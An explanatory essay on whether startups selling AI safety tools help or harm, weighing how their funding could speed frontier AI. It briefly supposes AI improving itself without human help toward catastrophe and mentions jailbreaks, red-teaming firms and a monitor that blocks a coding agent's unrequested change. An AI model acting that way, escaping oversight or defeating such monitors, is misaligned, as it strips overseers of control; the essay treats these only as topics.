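# Do Startups That Build AI Safety Tools Do More Good Than Harm?

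## What safety-tool startups are and how the dispute began

A safety-tool startup is a young for-profit company whose product helps people understand, test, monitor or correct AI systems. Some founders believe that advanced AI could end in catastrophe and want their company to make that less likely. Critics, often from the same circles, reply that such a company may make catastrophe more likely, because it may bring money, customers or better technology to the firms that build the most powerful AI, and because the need for profit may pull it away from safety. The dispute is over whether these companies are net positive, meaning they leave the world better in expectation than if nobody had founded them. Most people in the dispute judge this mainly by the risk of catastrophe from AI.

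Much of the argument concerns timelines, meaning how long it will take AI to reach a given level, such as the ability to automate AI research. The pace of progress depends largely on frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general models. Capabilities are what an AI system can do, and alignment is the work of getting it to do what people intend.

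People who want advanced AI to come later mostly think that alignment research is behind. The consulting firm AE Studio, in *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* (2024), reported that most of the alignment researchers it surveyed thought the field was not on track to succeed, and concluded that humanity might well lose control of its future. More time would let researchers do more of the work and let governments write rules. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), some people in the field also fear recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more powerful AI without human help, because development could then move fast enough to end in catastrophe. Much of the dispute depends on whether people would use the extra time well, since anyone who doubts that they would has less reason to fear an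 AI startup.

Startups commonly pay for their growth with venture capital, money that investors put into young companies in exchange for shares. Most of these companies fail, and a venture fund earns its return from the few that grow very large. A founder who wants to hire safety researchers can raise far more from venture investors than from donors, but the investors expect growth.

### The kinds of company

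In late 2023 Eric Ho wrote *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas*, a list of businesses that might help with alignment. He had just left RippleMatch, a recruiting company he co-founded, because he was worried about catastrophic risk. Many of the businesses he listed now exist, and he runs one of them.

Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output. It raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation in February 2026, as it announced in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. Its product is a "model design environment", which PYMNTS's *Goodfire Raises $150 Million to Better Understand AI* describes as a platform for getting insight into models and data, improving a model's behaviour and monitoring it in use. Its customers include frontier developers. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let Goodfire's researchers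 analyse its models during training runs, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Some safety researchers oppose using interpretability during training.

Sellers and buyers of these tools can have close ties. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. ITHome's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, which summarises that report in Chinese, adds that Goodfire's managers thought the company would be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold to several developers. Anthropic had invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025.

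Evaluation companies test what models can do and how they behave. Vals, founded in 2024, sets models complex tasks in law, finance and software development, and keeps the tasks secret so that developers cannot train on the answers. It also has tests for cybersecurity and biosecurity. Developers pay to have their models tested, which co-founder Rayan Krishnan compares to a student paying to sit the SAT, the American college entrance exam, according to Inc. Russia. Vals has raised $40 million in a round led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. Developers use the results to find and fix weak points in their models, while other businesses use them to decide which model to buy. Much of what Vals sells therefore measures usefulness, and how far it counts as a safety company depends on which tests one considers.

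Red-teaming is a more hostile form of testing, in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave. Dina (2026) reported in *Schwartz* that Alice does this for Anthropic, Google and the model developer Cohere, and that it raised $140 million in August 2026.

Monitoring companies sell mostly to organisations that use AI. Apollo Research, which began as a non-profit evaluator, offers Watcher, a program that checks what a coding agent is about to do against what its user asked for. Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring* gives an example in which Watcher blocks an unrequested change to a live system, states a reason and keeps a record for the customer's security team.

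Security is a related business. Ho imagined an agent on every device that would read and listen along with the device's owner and step in when it noticed a scam or an attack. He thought such tools might also help frontier developers prevent theft of their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Other companies work against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. A commenter on Jacques Thibodeau's *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?* (2025), the post that shaped much of the current dispute, praised Gray Swan AI and Haize Labs for this work.

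Ho's closest idea to insurance and standards was an auditor. Companies that deploy AI would pay for software that tracks whether they follow required practices, and for people to come and check. An insurer would need much the same evidence to price a policy. Ho expected compliance auditing to become a bigger business than testing for dangerous capabilities, which he thought would need a lot of manual work for some time.

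The last kind of company uses AI to do safety research. Thibodeau's organisation, Coordinal Research, works on this, though he wrote in April 2025 that it had spent two months moving towards non-profit status and was still undecided. Critics watch this kind of company closely because a system that can automate safety research can probably automate other AI research.

### From a list of ideas to a quarrel

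Ho favoured companies largely because of scale. A business with investors can grow larger than donations would allow, and it attracts people who would never join a non-profit. He guessed that customers would come to spend a mid to high single-digit percentage of their AI budgets on risk and compliance. A startup could begin with the short-term faults that customers pay to fix, then work up to the long-term dangers. He also conceded that it is hard to advance safety without making AI more capable or easier to deploy, a point critics would later press. He still preferred advancing safety and capabilities together to advancing capabilities alone.

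*AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, based its argument on the gap in funding. By its figures, investors were then putting more than $67 billion a year into AI, compared with $250 million for AI safety. These figures are now out of date, but they explain why commercial money looked attractive.

AE Studio's 2024 essay was the fullest call to action, and it addressed the objections that a safety startup might improve algorithms, raise demand for AI, make other companies look more responsible than they are, or gradually shift to capabilities work. AE Studio answered that far more people already worked on capabilities than on alignment, so a few safety companies would add a negligible amount. It added that such companies might even draw capital and staff away from firms with no interest in alignment. In its survey of more than a hundred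 grant-funded alignment researchers, about 70% disagreed with a ban on alignment research that might also advance capabilities. That is some evidence of opinion in the field, but the question was about research, and a researcher can accept a risky experiment while opposing a company that must grow. AE Studio also had a stake in the answer, since it used the same essay to invite readers to do consulting work with it and to offer investors introductions to safety startups.

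On 18 April 2025 Thibodeau, an alignment researcher who had spent three years going back and forth about founding a company, raised the question on LessWrong, a forum where much of this community meets. He was prompted by the launch of Mechanize, a startup that former staff of the research group Epoch AI had founded to automate work, which had set off an argument in the same community. Thibodeau described the advice he had been getting as "constant whiplash", since the same adviser sometimes took the opposite view a month later. A founder who proposed an evaluation company would hear that it was doing the developers' work for them, that its tests would not carry over to superintelligent systems, and that it would help the developers look safer than they were. A founder who proposed work on jailbreaks would hear that somebody would solve the problem eventually and that it had little to do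 with the core of alignment. Critics thought automated research sounded like capabilities research, even if the founder promised to keep away from the frontier.

The objections concern different kinds of work, so they conflict less than they seem to. In Thibodeau's account, critics say that work on jailbreaks does little good, but none of them say it does harm. They do say that automated research does harm, and they make both complaints about evaluations. A founder who treats these objections as a single verdict on startups will be confused. Thibodeau saw three options: a founder could stay in research or non-profit work, build something harmless that doesn't address the important problems, or follow their gut and build the controversial company. Outside cybersecurity and evaluations, he found it hard to think of a market that was both large and important for safety.

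### Harmless or helpful

Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, wrote the top comment on the post. Habryka thought almost all startups were "really great" and saw harm in a small set, chiefly those that bet on building very powerful general AI or that speed up AI-driven research. Habryka argued that people who expect such technology before everyone else also see the profit in it first, so they build it surprisingly often. The AI art companies Midjourney and Suno seemed good for the world to Habryka, who allowed that they might also drive investment into AI, perhaps enough to make them harmful on balance.

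Another participant objected that this avoided the question, which was about startups meant to help with AI safety. A further commenter agreed with Habryka but feared that the answer would close the discussion. This commenter wanted more clarity on something people were saying, that "any AI startup is bad because it increases AI investment and therefore reduces timelines". Neither Habryka nor the commenter defended that view.

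One participant then distinguished being net positive from being substantially positive for safety, which the discussion had treated as one question. A company is net positive in the ordinary sense if it avoids harm in expectation and helps in any way at all. The participant guessed that almost any technology startup with reasonable people in charge could manage that, provided it does not "accelerate things". How to build a company that is substantially positive for safety was, in the participant's view, a very different question. A music generator, for example, may be net positive without contributing to alignment, and an interpretability company may do some harm while contributing a good deal to it. Those who hold the view about investment deny that any AI startup can meet the condition about acceleration.

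That view is the strong claim that every AI startup shortens timelines enough to be harmful. Hardly anyone disputes the weaker claim that some do, and Habryka's comment is one version of it. Few people openly defend the strong claim. The participant who came closest wrote that, as far as they could tell, every for-profit company founded by safety-conscious people had been net negative. They then withdrew the statement as too general and said they should have written that every generalist frontier AI company had been net negative, whereas narrow companies that offer a useful service and have almost no chance of accelerating general AI were probably net positive.

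The strong claim is still worth examining, because weaker versions of it lead people to suspect any new company by default. In *AI safety needs startups* (2026), one side still wants any safety startup to meet a very high standard, arguing that for-profit safety has failed many times. The other side replies that there are too few examples to call this a pattern.

### The links in the argument

The argument from investment is a chain, and one can write it roughly as a product:

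harm = money raised × additionality × pass-through × time lost per dollar × risk added per unit of time

Additionality is the share of a startup's funding that would not otherwise have gone into AI. Pass-through is the share of its money that ends up paying for frontier development. The first three factors determine how much new money reaches a frontier developer, and the fourth converts that money into time. This argument alone supports the strong claim only if the product of these factors outweighs the good done by each AI startup, even one that trains no large models and sells only to banks. A very small value for any factor can make the whole product small.

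A startup could also shorten timelines without passing on any of its own funding. Some customers don't buy AI because it is unreliable, so a product that makes it more reliable raises the developers' revenue. The safety method itself could also make models more capable. A likely example from Ho's list is a company that would supply expert data labellers for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. Ho meant the experts to supply examples of safe and unsafe behaviour, but such labellers were already in high demand among frontier developers.

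The benefit to weigh against all this depends on whether a method that works on today's systems and customers' problems will also work on far more capable AI. The critics of evaluations in Thibodeau's post thought it would not. Marius Hobbhahn's *The case for AGI safety products* (2026) argues that some products can be profitable and make a real difference to safety, at least for AI able to automate safety research, though Hobbhahn is less sure about superintelligence.

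Incentives affect every other link, since a company's effects depend on what it goes on to sell. Hobbhahn, who is at Apollo Research, had answered Ho's list with a warning about evaluation companies. Such a company might set out to test the most advanced models, then find that only a few organisations build them and that many more customers would pay well for tests of ordinary systems. In January 2026 Apollo Research announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, with a separate team to build products (Apollo Research, 2026). A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.

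## How money raised by one startup could reach frontier AI

The argument that any AI startup brings advanced AI sooner rests on four premises:

1. A startup raises money from investors.
2. Some of that money would not otherwise have gone into AI.
3. Some of the new money reaches frontier developers.
4. The extra money speeds up the developers' work.

Nobody disputes that venture-backed startups raise money, but the argument largely doesn't apply to a company funded by customer payments from the start. The other premises can be true to varying degrees.

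### Whether the money is new to AI

Suppose a venture firm puts $3 million into an interpretability startup. If the firm had already decided to spend that money on AI, another AI company would have received it, so the investment adds no money to AI. The startup might even slow frontier development slightly, if the other company would have spent more on frontier models. But if the $3 million would have gone to a biotechnology company, and a second investor hears of the deal and backs a similar AI startup, each dollar the firm invests brings more than one dollar into AI.

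How much new money reaches AI therefore depends largely on who invests. A fund that specialises in AI adds little, and a general technology fund adds more. A donor who would otherwise have supported a non-profit outside the field may provide the money most clearly new to AI. This is awkward for safety founders, because investors who care about their mission may be the ones who add the most new money to AI.

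Two commenters on LessWrong argued over this in 2026, after one of them asked why people who fear AI also promote it and invest in it. The questioner calculated that if AI has a one in eight chance of killing eight billion people, the expected loss is a billion lives. Spread evenly over total AI investment of just under $2 trillion, that is about one life for every $2,000. The other commenter replied that the effect is not linear, because an AI company that takes your money will choose to raise less from somebody else. Its total funding rises a little, but by less than you put in, and it gets a better interest rate and spends less effort on fundraising. The questioner thought investment generally has the opposite effect, with one person's dollar encouraging a second person to invest a dollar, which then serves as collateral for borrowing two more.

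The objection to the calculation is sound. The calculation treats the average harm per dollar as the harm of one more dollar, but if other investors would replace a withheld dollar, withholding it changes almost nothing. The claim that investors follow one another is also plausible in some conditions. A company in an unproven field may raise nothing until somebody invests first, but when a company already has more willing investors than it needs, an extra one mostly displaces another.

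Economists call these effects crowding out and crowding in. Many of their studies concern government venture funds, because researchers can test whether public money increases or reduces private investment. A review by Kirihata found that more researchers support crowding in than crowding out. *Government Venture Capital* (2026) used records from a large Chinese commercial bank and found that companies with government venture funding also borrowed and invested more, while companies with private venture funding showed no such pattern. This is an association, and government funds may simply choose companies that are about to expand. The study also found effects on companies that had no venture funding but were linked to funded ones through supply chains, which matters here because a frontier developer is often a startup's supplier.

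A study of 280 Chinese cities over 20 years, described in ECGI's *The hidden tradeoff in public venture capital*, found that government funds increased early-stage venture investment but reduced the number of new companies. Capital moved into the industries that the government favoured and away from others. For the investment argument, this counts as new money for the favoured industry even if total investment stays the same. A fashionable AI startup could similarly draw capital into AI from other fields.

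These findings apply poorly to a private seed round, a startup's first substantial round of investment. Government programmes try to supply venture capital where young companies are short of it (Quas, 2022), whereas AI companies have been raising very large sums in 2026. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* found that government funds there favour manufacturing and more mature companies. It also compared cities and found that government venture investment rose by 0.38% after a policy reform for each 1% of extra reliance on subsidies beforehand. That figure measures how far cities switched to venture funding, so it can't be used to estimate how many private dollars follow each private dollar invested. The studies make both cases credible but don't establish how large either effect would be for AI.

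A funding round can also encourage other people to found companies. If an interpretability startup reaches a billion-dollar valuation, other founders may enter the same market, hire engineers and buy models. This effect should be strongest where investors still doubt that a market exists. Few investors in 2026 need to see a small seed round to believe that AI is promising, since Anthropic alone filed in October for a share sale that could raise as much as $100 billion. They probably learn more about safety products than about AI in general from a safety startup's success. Still, the startup's imitators may care less about safety than it does, and their spending could also reach frontier AI.

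### Buying shares and funding a company

People who worry about AI often ask whether they should own shares in AI companies, but the answer doesn't necessarily apply to startups. Someone who buys listed shares usually buys them from another shareholder, so the company receives nothing. Large funds also offset most of the effect of a small purchase, because they sell when the price rises above what they think a share is worth and buy when it falls below. Both LessWrong commenters thought that one ordinary person's shares make little direct difference.

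Trading a company's shares may still have a small effect on it, because a higher share price lets it raise money on better terms, buy other companies with its own shares and pay staff partly in stock. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) argued in *Analyzing divestment* that the first dollar of divestment is extremely effective. Since selling a little costs an investor very little, he thought many people should hold less of companies they consider harmful. An interview published by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, compared divestment with ethical consumption. When someone stops eating meat, the price falls slightly and others eat slightly more, so production falls by less than that person used to eat. How much less depends on how strongly buyers and producers respond to the price, and the same is true of shares.

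A seed investor's money, by contrast, goes directly to the company and pays for things that might not otherwise exist. Evidence that small share purchases have no effect therefore doesn't show that funding a startup is harmless. But funding a startup isn't necessarily harmful either, because the startup is usually not a frontier developer, and its money would still have to reach one.

### How the money travels

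Buying access to models is the most direct route. Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, tracks what more than 70,000 American businesses pay for AI. TechInformed reports that in Ramp's summer 2026 data, the median venture-backed business that paid for AI spent $76 per employee a month. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* put the top 1% of all firms at about $7,450, less than half an engineer's typical monthly pay. That implies an engineer earns at least $14,900 a month, so the $76 median is about half a percent of an engineer's pay. By the summer, the top 1% were spending nearly $10,000 per employee, according to UA.News' *Spending on AI tokens rose only 1.5% in August–September*.

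Some young AI companies spend much more on AI. 404 Media's *Startups Brag They Spend More Money on AI Than Human Employees* describes Swan AI, a four-person startup with an AI bill of $113,000 in one month, or about $28,000 a person. The founder of another startup, the General Intelligence Company, said that on some days it spent more on models than on salaries. These founders boast about their bills, so their companies are a poor guide to what a typical startup spends. But a few heavy buyers account for much of the total, so the median doesn't show how much startups spend overall. The Information reported that more than 800 venture-backed startups spent an average of $2,600 a month on OpenAI's products in 2023, while the median spent $80.

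Ramp's figures for venture-backed firms also cover companies of every kind, and AI companies probably spend more than the rest. Investors may increase this spending, since Ramp (2026) attributed the high share of venture-backed businesses that pay for AI, 80% in spring 2026, to investors influencing their companies to use the latest tools. A safety startup may pay frontier developers almost nothing if it studies small open models on its own computers, or a great deal if it runs thousands of automated attacks on commercial models.

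Only part of each payment goes towards building better models. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion of it, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, on serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). It spent at least $5.9 billion, or 36 cents per dollar, on computing for training, research and its own internal use. After serving costs, at most 85 cents of a customer's dollar could go towards development. Fees to cloud companies and marketing costs reduce that to 66 cents on average.

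These figures are higher than some people in the dispute assume. One LessWrong commenter guessed that if a fiction contest led entrants to spend a few thousand dollars on models, developers would have a few hundred left for training. Based on Anthropic's accounts, they would have over a thousand. The guess would have been closer in the first half of 2025, when only 12 cents of each dollar remained after serving costs. That share has since risen sharply as the business has become profitable to run.

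Money spent on renting computing power reaches frontier developers less directly. It goes to cloud companies and chipmakers, which may invest some of it in those developers. Amazon has put about $18 billion into Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). In the short term, though, a startup that rents chips competes with developers for them. Anthropic states that its customers want more computing than it can supply, so competition for chips may raise its costs or make it wait. Over several years, the same demand encourages suppliers to build more, which helps everyone who needs chips. Whether the startup's spending helps or hinders frontier developers therefore depends on how soon advanced AI arrives.

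Competition for staff can also hinder or help frontier developers. An engineer who joins a safety startup can't work for a frontier developer, and the startup's offer may force the developer to pay more. AE Studio counted this as a benefit of safety companies. But a startup may also train people who later move to a developer, or a developer may buy the company, as OpenAI considered doing with Goodfire. Hiring by startups in general has been weak. Carta's *State of Startup Compensation H2 2025* recorded 26,030 new hires at venture-backed companies in January 2026, the slowest January since 2018. That figure covers all kinds of jobs, and researchers who can train frontier models are a much smaller group.

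Money sometimes moves from frontier developers to startups. Goodfire sells to these developers, and Vals charges them for tests. The developers presumably expect to gain more than they pay, and whether they gain sales, capability or safety matters more than the payment.

### Ordinary AI startups

Oliver Habryka thinks that few startups do harm, but that drawing investment into AI might make even a good one harmful. In the discussion under *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?*, he was less sure about Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, than about Midjourney and Suno. Whether Elicit did more good than harm was "not super obvious" to him, but he did not think it was making the world much worse. He considered whether it shortened AI timelines much, made the eventual jump in capabilities more sudden, or used up the political goodwill that governments and companies would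 need to coordinate.

Habryka was partly answering a question about norms. He did not want a culture in which everything people do has to help AI safety, since most companies do good by solving ordinary problems for their customers. A norm against every AI startup would forbid many useful companies to prevent a harm that is small for most of them. Advice against such a norm can be right even if a few of the permitted companies do slightly more harm than good.

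His view leaves open where to draw the line. Another participant in the discussion put Midjourney and Suno in the same "neutral / debatable" group as the coding companies Replit and Cursor, because all four apply AI to a particular problem. Classifying companies by where their money goes would separate some within such a group. A coding company that resells a frontier model pays a large share of its income to the developers of general models, while an art company that trains its own image models pays them little.

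### A seed round, dollar by dollar

An imaginary safety startup raises $3 million and spends it all on staff and AI over two years. Each employee costs $15,000 a month, roughly the engineer's pay implied by Ramp's comparison. If the startup also spends $76 a month per employee on AI, as the median venture-backed firm does, AI takes up 0.5% of the budget. If it spends $10,000 a month per employee, close to what the top 1% spend, AI takes up 40%. The additionality figures below are assumptions, and the last step uses Anthropic's accounts.

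| Step | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $3,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Share new to AI | 10%, leaving $300,000 | 100%, leaving $3,000,000 |
| Share spent on frontier models | 0.5%, leaving $1,500 | 40%, leaving $1,200,000 |
| Share that pays for development | 36%, leaving $540 | 85%, leaving $1,020,000 |

The high case is almost 1,900 times the low one. Most of the gap comes from spending on models, which differs 80-fold between the two cases. Additionality differs by a factor of ten, and the developer's use of the money by less than three. A founder also has more control over spending on models than over what investors would have done otherwise. Both cases overstate the total because they assume that all AI spending goes to frontier developers, while Ramp also counts other suppliers.

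The table leaves out any money the round attracts from others. If each dollar raised attracted another dollar of investment and two of debt, as the LessWrong questioner supposed, and other startups spent it all in the same way, the high case would rise to about $4.1 million, more than the startup raised. That would require every uncertain assumption to favor a higher figure. But even without the extra money, a third of the round reaches frontier development in the high case, so it would be wrong to assume that pass-through is always negligible.

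Anthropic's computing for training, research and internal use cost at least $33 million a day in the first half of 2026. The money in the low case would pay for about a second and a half of that computing, and the money in the high case for about 45 minutes. Paying for 45 minutes of computing would not necessarily bring advanced AI 45 minutes closer.

### Whether more money speeds the work

A developer that already has all the money it can use would gain little from another customer. On paper, Anthropic looks close to that point. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the company has raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion at the end of June. According to *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Understanding AI, 2026), only two companies outside banking, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had larger cash reserves. Anthropic's immediate shortage is of computing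 power, which it buys 12 to 18 months ahead, so an extra million dollars can't buy much more training this month.

Revenue still affects how much computing power Anthropic is willing to order. Tom's Hardware puts its deals for future capacity at roughly $800 billion, and it will need far higher sales to pay for them. Hindustan Times reported that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could go bankrupt if it planned for revenue to grow tenfold a year and it grew only fivefold. A customer's payment therefore matters partly as evidence of future demand, which can justify an order much larger than the payment. One startup provides very little of this evidence, since it would spend $600,000 a year even in the high case, and nearly 12,000 organisations already pay Anthropic at least $100,000.

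OpenAI depends more on outside money. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites figures that put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion. OpenAI therefore has to keep persuading investors, and the amount they will pay can change quickly. In autumn 2026 it cut the target for its latest funding round by about $10 billion, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by UA.News. A change of that size in investors' expectations is larger than the combined purchases of thousands of small startups. The investment argument is therefore more plausible for a startup that changes what investors believe about AI than for one that only pays its monthly bill.

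## How much sooner extra investment would bring advanced AI

Nobody has measured how much sooner a given amount of extra investment would bring advanced AI. People have guessed at the effect of single events, mainly the release of ChatGPT, and have built models of how AI progress depends on computing power. Both approaches suggest that an ordinary startup's funding brings advanced AI forward by minutes or hours, though neither rules out a rare company with a much larger effect.

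### The ChatGPT estimates

In January 2023 Paul Christiano published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defending his work on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. OpenAI had released ChatGPT two months earlier. Oliver Habryka objected in the comments that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and had raised OpenAI's valuation. He estimated that its effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research, and he gave RLHF most of the credit, which Christiano disputed.

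Christiano also thought the $10 billion was unreasonable. He argued that if one product release counted for that much, then so should the founding of OpenAI, the decisions of Google's leaders, Microsoft's willingness to invest and the surprising success of the transformer (the network design behind modern language models). Together, these effects would far exceed the amount by which AI investment could have varied. He asked Habryka how much investment there was in total.

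Habryka's guess for total AI investment in 2023 was $200–500 billion. About $100 billion of this went to new startups and organisations, and $100–400 billion was spending inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. He thought the total could vary by about 50% from year to year, and that about half of this variation, or $50–125 billion, depended on which products took off. His estimate of $10 billion for ChatGPT was 8–20% of that amount. This seemed about right to him for the biggest AI product in years, and even 40% would not have seemed crazy.

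This settled most of the disagreement about dollars. Christiano had not realised how broadly Habryka was defining AI investment, and said he was probably happy to agree that ChatGPT had raised it by 2 to 5%. He also corrected his own objection, noting that the causes' shares of the variance add up to 100% but the sizes of their effects don't have to. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, for example, a hundred independent causes can each move it by $10 billion.

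Another commenter thought the total was too high. If four large technology companies each invested $50 billion in AI, each would be paying for about 55,000 people and their equipment, which seemed too many for companies with 100,000 to 200,000 staff. The commenter guessed $50 billion for all the large companies together. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for startups gives a total of $150 billion, of which $10 billion is about 7%. But a smaller total makes it less likely that one product brought in $10 billion of investment.

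Christiano guessed that a 2 to 5% increase in total investment would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI) forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. The answer would depend on how fast investment was already growing, how much of that growth was self-reinforcing, how quickly returns diminished and how much skilled people mattered. He guessed that the ChatGPT release, including its effects beyond investment, had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks, and added that he hadn't thought about it much.

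Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks. He expected much of the $10 billion to go to work aimed directly at AGI, and he had long assumed, with great uncertainty, that a dollar spent on such work shortens timelines ten times as much as one spent on AI applications. He therefore counted the ChatGPT money as three to five times as harmful as average AI money. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka went higher because he believed that new investment attracts more investment, and because he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between developers. When Reuters reported in February 2023 that ChatGPT had the fastest-growing user base on record, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

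Habryka considered the two answers fairly close, and they were close for people who expected AGI to be years away. Both are quick guesses from a comment thread, but they come from two informed people who disagreed about almost everything else, and they concern an extreme case, ChatGPT. A $40 million funding round is 1/250 of $10 billion, so scaling in proportion reduces Christiano's one to two weeks to 40 to 80 minutes and Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks to 5 to 11 hours. This scaling favors the critics, since few startups have any chance of starting a race between Google and Microsoft.

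### What would have happened anyway

Agreeing on a percentage did not settle how much of the money would have come later without ChatGPT. Christiano thought ChatGPT mattered because people had badly underestimated language models. He thought they would have noticed eventually, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4, so ChatGPT mostly made investment happen sooner. He wanted to ask how many dollars came earlier and how much earlier they came, and called replaceability "a huge correction term".

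Habryka was less confident that somebody else would have done the same thing. By his estimate, about a year and a half passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and no other developer focused on capabilities set up its own RLHF system in that time. He didn't count Anthropic, because many of the same people worked there. Christiano answered that the OpenAI team behind ChatGPT would have built something equally good without his work. He thought they disagreed about technology in general, because he tends to explain it by fundamentals and Habryka sees a larger role for chance.

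A third participant pointed out that several causes can each deserve full credit for the same result. If two founders would never have started a company without each other, each is responsible for all of its impact, and their separate effects add up to twice that impact. ChatGPT, OpenAI's founders and Google's managers could therefore all have had large effects. For the same reason, dividing total progress among everyone who contributed doesn't give a startup's effect.

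Christiano's framing is more useful for a startup. Suppose a safety company's product persuades investors to put $100 million into AI, and a rival would have launched the same product six months later. The company has then moved $100 million forward by six months, which is much less than adding $100 million every year from then on. Applying the same reasoning to himself, Christiano later guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had put him among the top 100 people accelerating AI, though not the top ten, and had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. If a central researcher at OpenAI brought it closer by only days, a small company that buys access to models probably has a far smaller effect.

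### Whether Anthropic cost three to five months

A much larger estimate came from a mid-2023 online argument over whether a careful AI company could reduce risk by staying at the frontier. A critic guessed that Anthropic's existence had shortened timelines by three to five months within about nine months, mainly because OpenAI had probably released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it would have without a competitor. The critic saw almost no other company at that level, and so thought OpenAI could have taken its time if Anthropic hadn't existed. The critic also argued that each new feature put pressure on rivals to respond.

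The defender of careful companies replied that releasing a product some months early is very different from bringing advanced AI forward by the same number of months. The critic thought advanced AI would come forward by at least as many months as the product did, because early releases also attract money and staff early, and AI then helps to build better AI. The defender thought that number was closer to a maximum. Nearly all the investment, demonstrations and new staff would have come before advanced AI anyway, so getting them three months early can't easily bring advanced AI forward by more than three months.

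There were reasons to expect less than three. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, research would have continued in the meantime, and existing developers had enough money to work at nearly full speed. GPT-4 would have been just as impressive when it came out. Policymakers would also have paid attention later, which matters to anyone who hopes regulation will slow AI.

The effect of an earlier release depends on what drives investment. If ChatGPT's release triggered investment that then grew as fast as people could organise it, an earlier release would bring everything forward. If investors respond to what AI can visibly do, the timing of one release matters little once GPT-4 is out. The defender guessed that the truth lies between the two, which seems right and makes an estimate of three to five months look too high, even for Anthropic. The defender had worried more about this acceleration in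 mid-2022, before ChatGPT, and thought the harm from one more competitor had fallen since. The same reasoning suggests a still smaller effect for a company founded in 2026, when every large technology firm already invests heavily in AI.

### A model of computing power and progress

One way to estimate the effect of extra investment is to model how progress responds to computing power, which is what most of the money buys. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a simple model that measures progress by the time horizon, a metric from the AI evaluation organisation METR. The time horizon is the length of software task that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

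The model has two equations. One links the time horizon, Y, to training:

Y = F(A × C)

C is the computing power that goes into training, and A measures how efficiently algorithms use it, so a developer can double A × C by buying twice as many chips or by finding algorithms that are twice as good. F can be any smooth function. The other equation describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

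E is the computing power that researchers use for experiments. A larger λ means that experiments are more productive, and a larger β means that new ideas become harder to find as algorithms improve.

If experimental computing grows steadily, algorithms end up improving at λ/β times its growth rate. When training and experimental computing grow in step, the two equations combine into one:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of total research computing

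Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training computing rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. Both the time horizon and research computing had grown at steady rates since 2019, so γ must have been roughly constant. The time horizon's growth rate is then proportional to that of computing power, so if computing power grows half as fast, the time horizon does too. With Whitfill and colleagues' values of about 0.45 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β, the time horizon grows nearly 90% as fast as computing power. The two grew at almost the same rate in OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025.

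A test of whether γ is constant used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of computing. If γ is constant, the logarithm of the time horizon should therefore rise in a straight line with the logarithm of computing, at the same slope in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, and 95% after a correction for models whose size did not suit the amount of data. The evidence is limited because there were only 30 data points, most time horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and the line levelled off a little at the top.

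Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending forecast, in which growth in computing slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. If developers' future progress depends this heavily on computing, a serious fall in investment would delay advanced AI by years. A small rise in investment would bring it sooner, but by much less.

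### When AI does the research

The strong link to computing depends on the second equation's assumption that only experimental computing improves algorithms, so a shortage of researchers, human or artificial, never slows progress. The assumption also rules out a software-only acceleration, in which AI systems improve algorithms so quickly that progress speeds up without more chips. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers, but not AI researchers, to the equation, halving the growth of computing reduced the growth of the time horizon by 45% instead of 50%.

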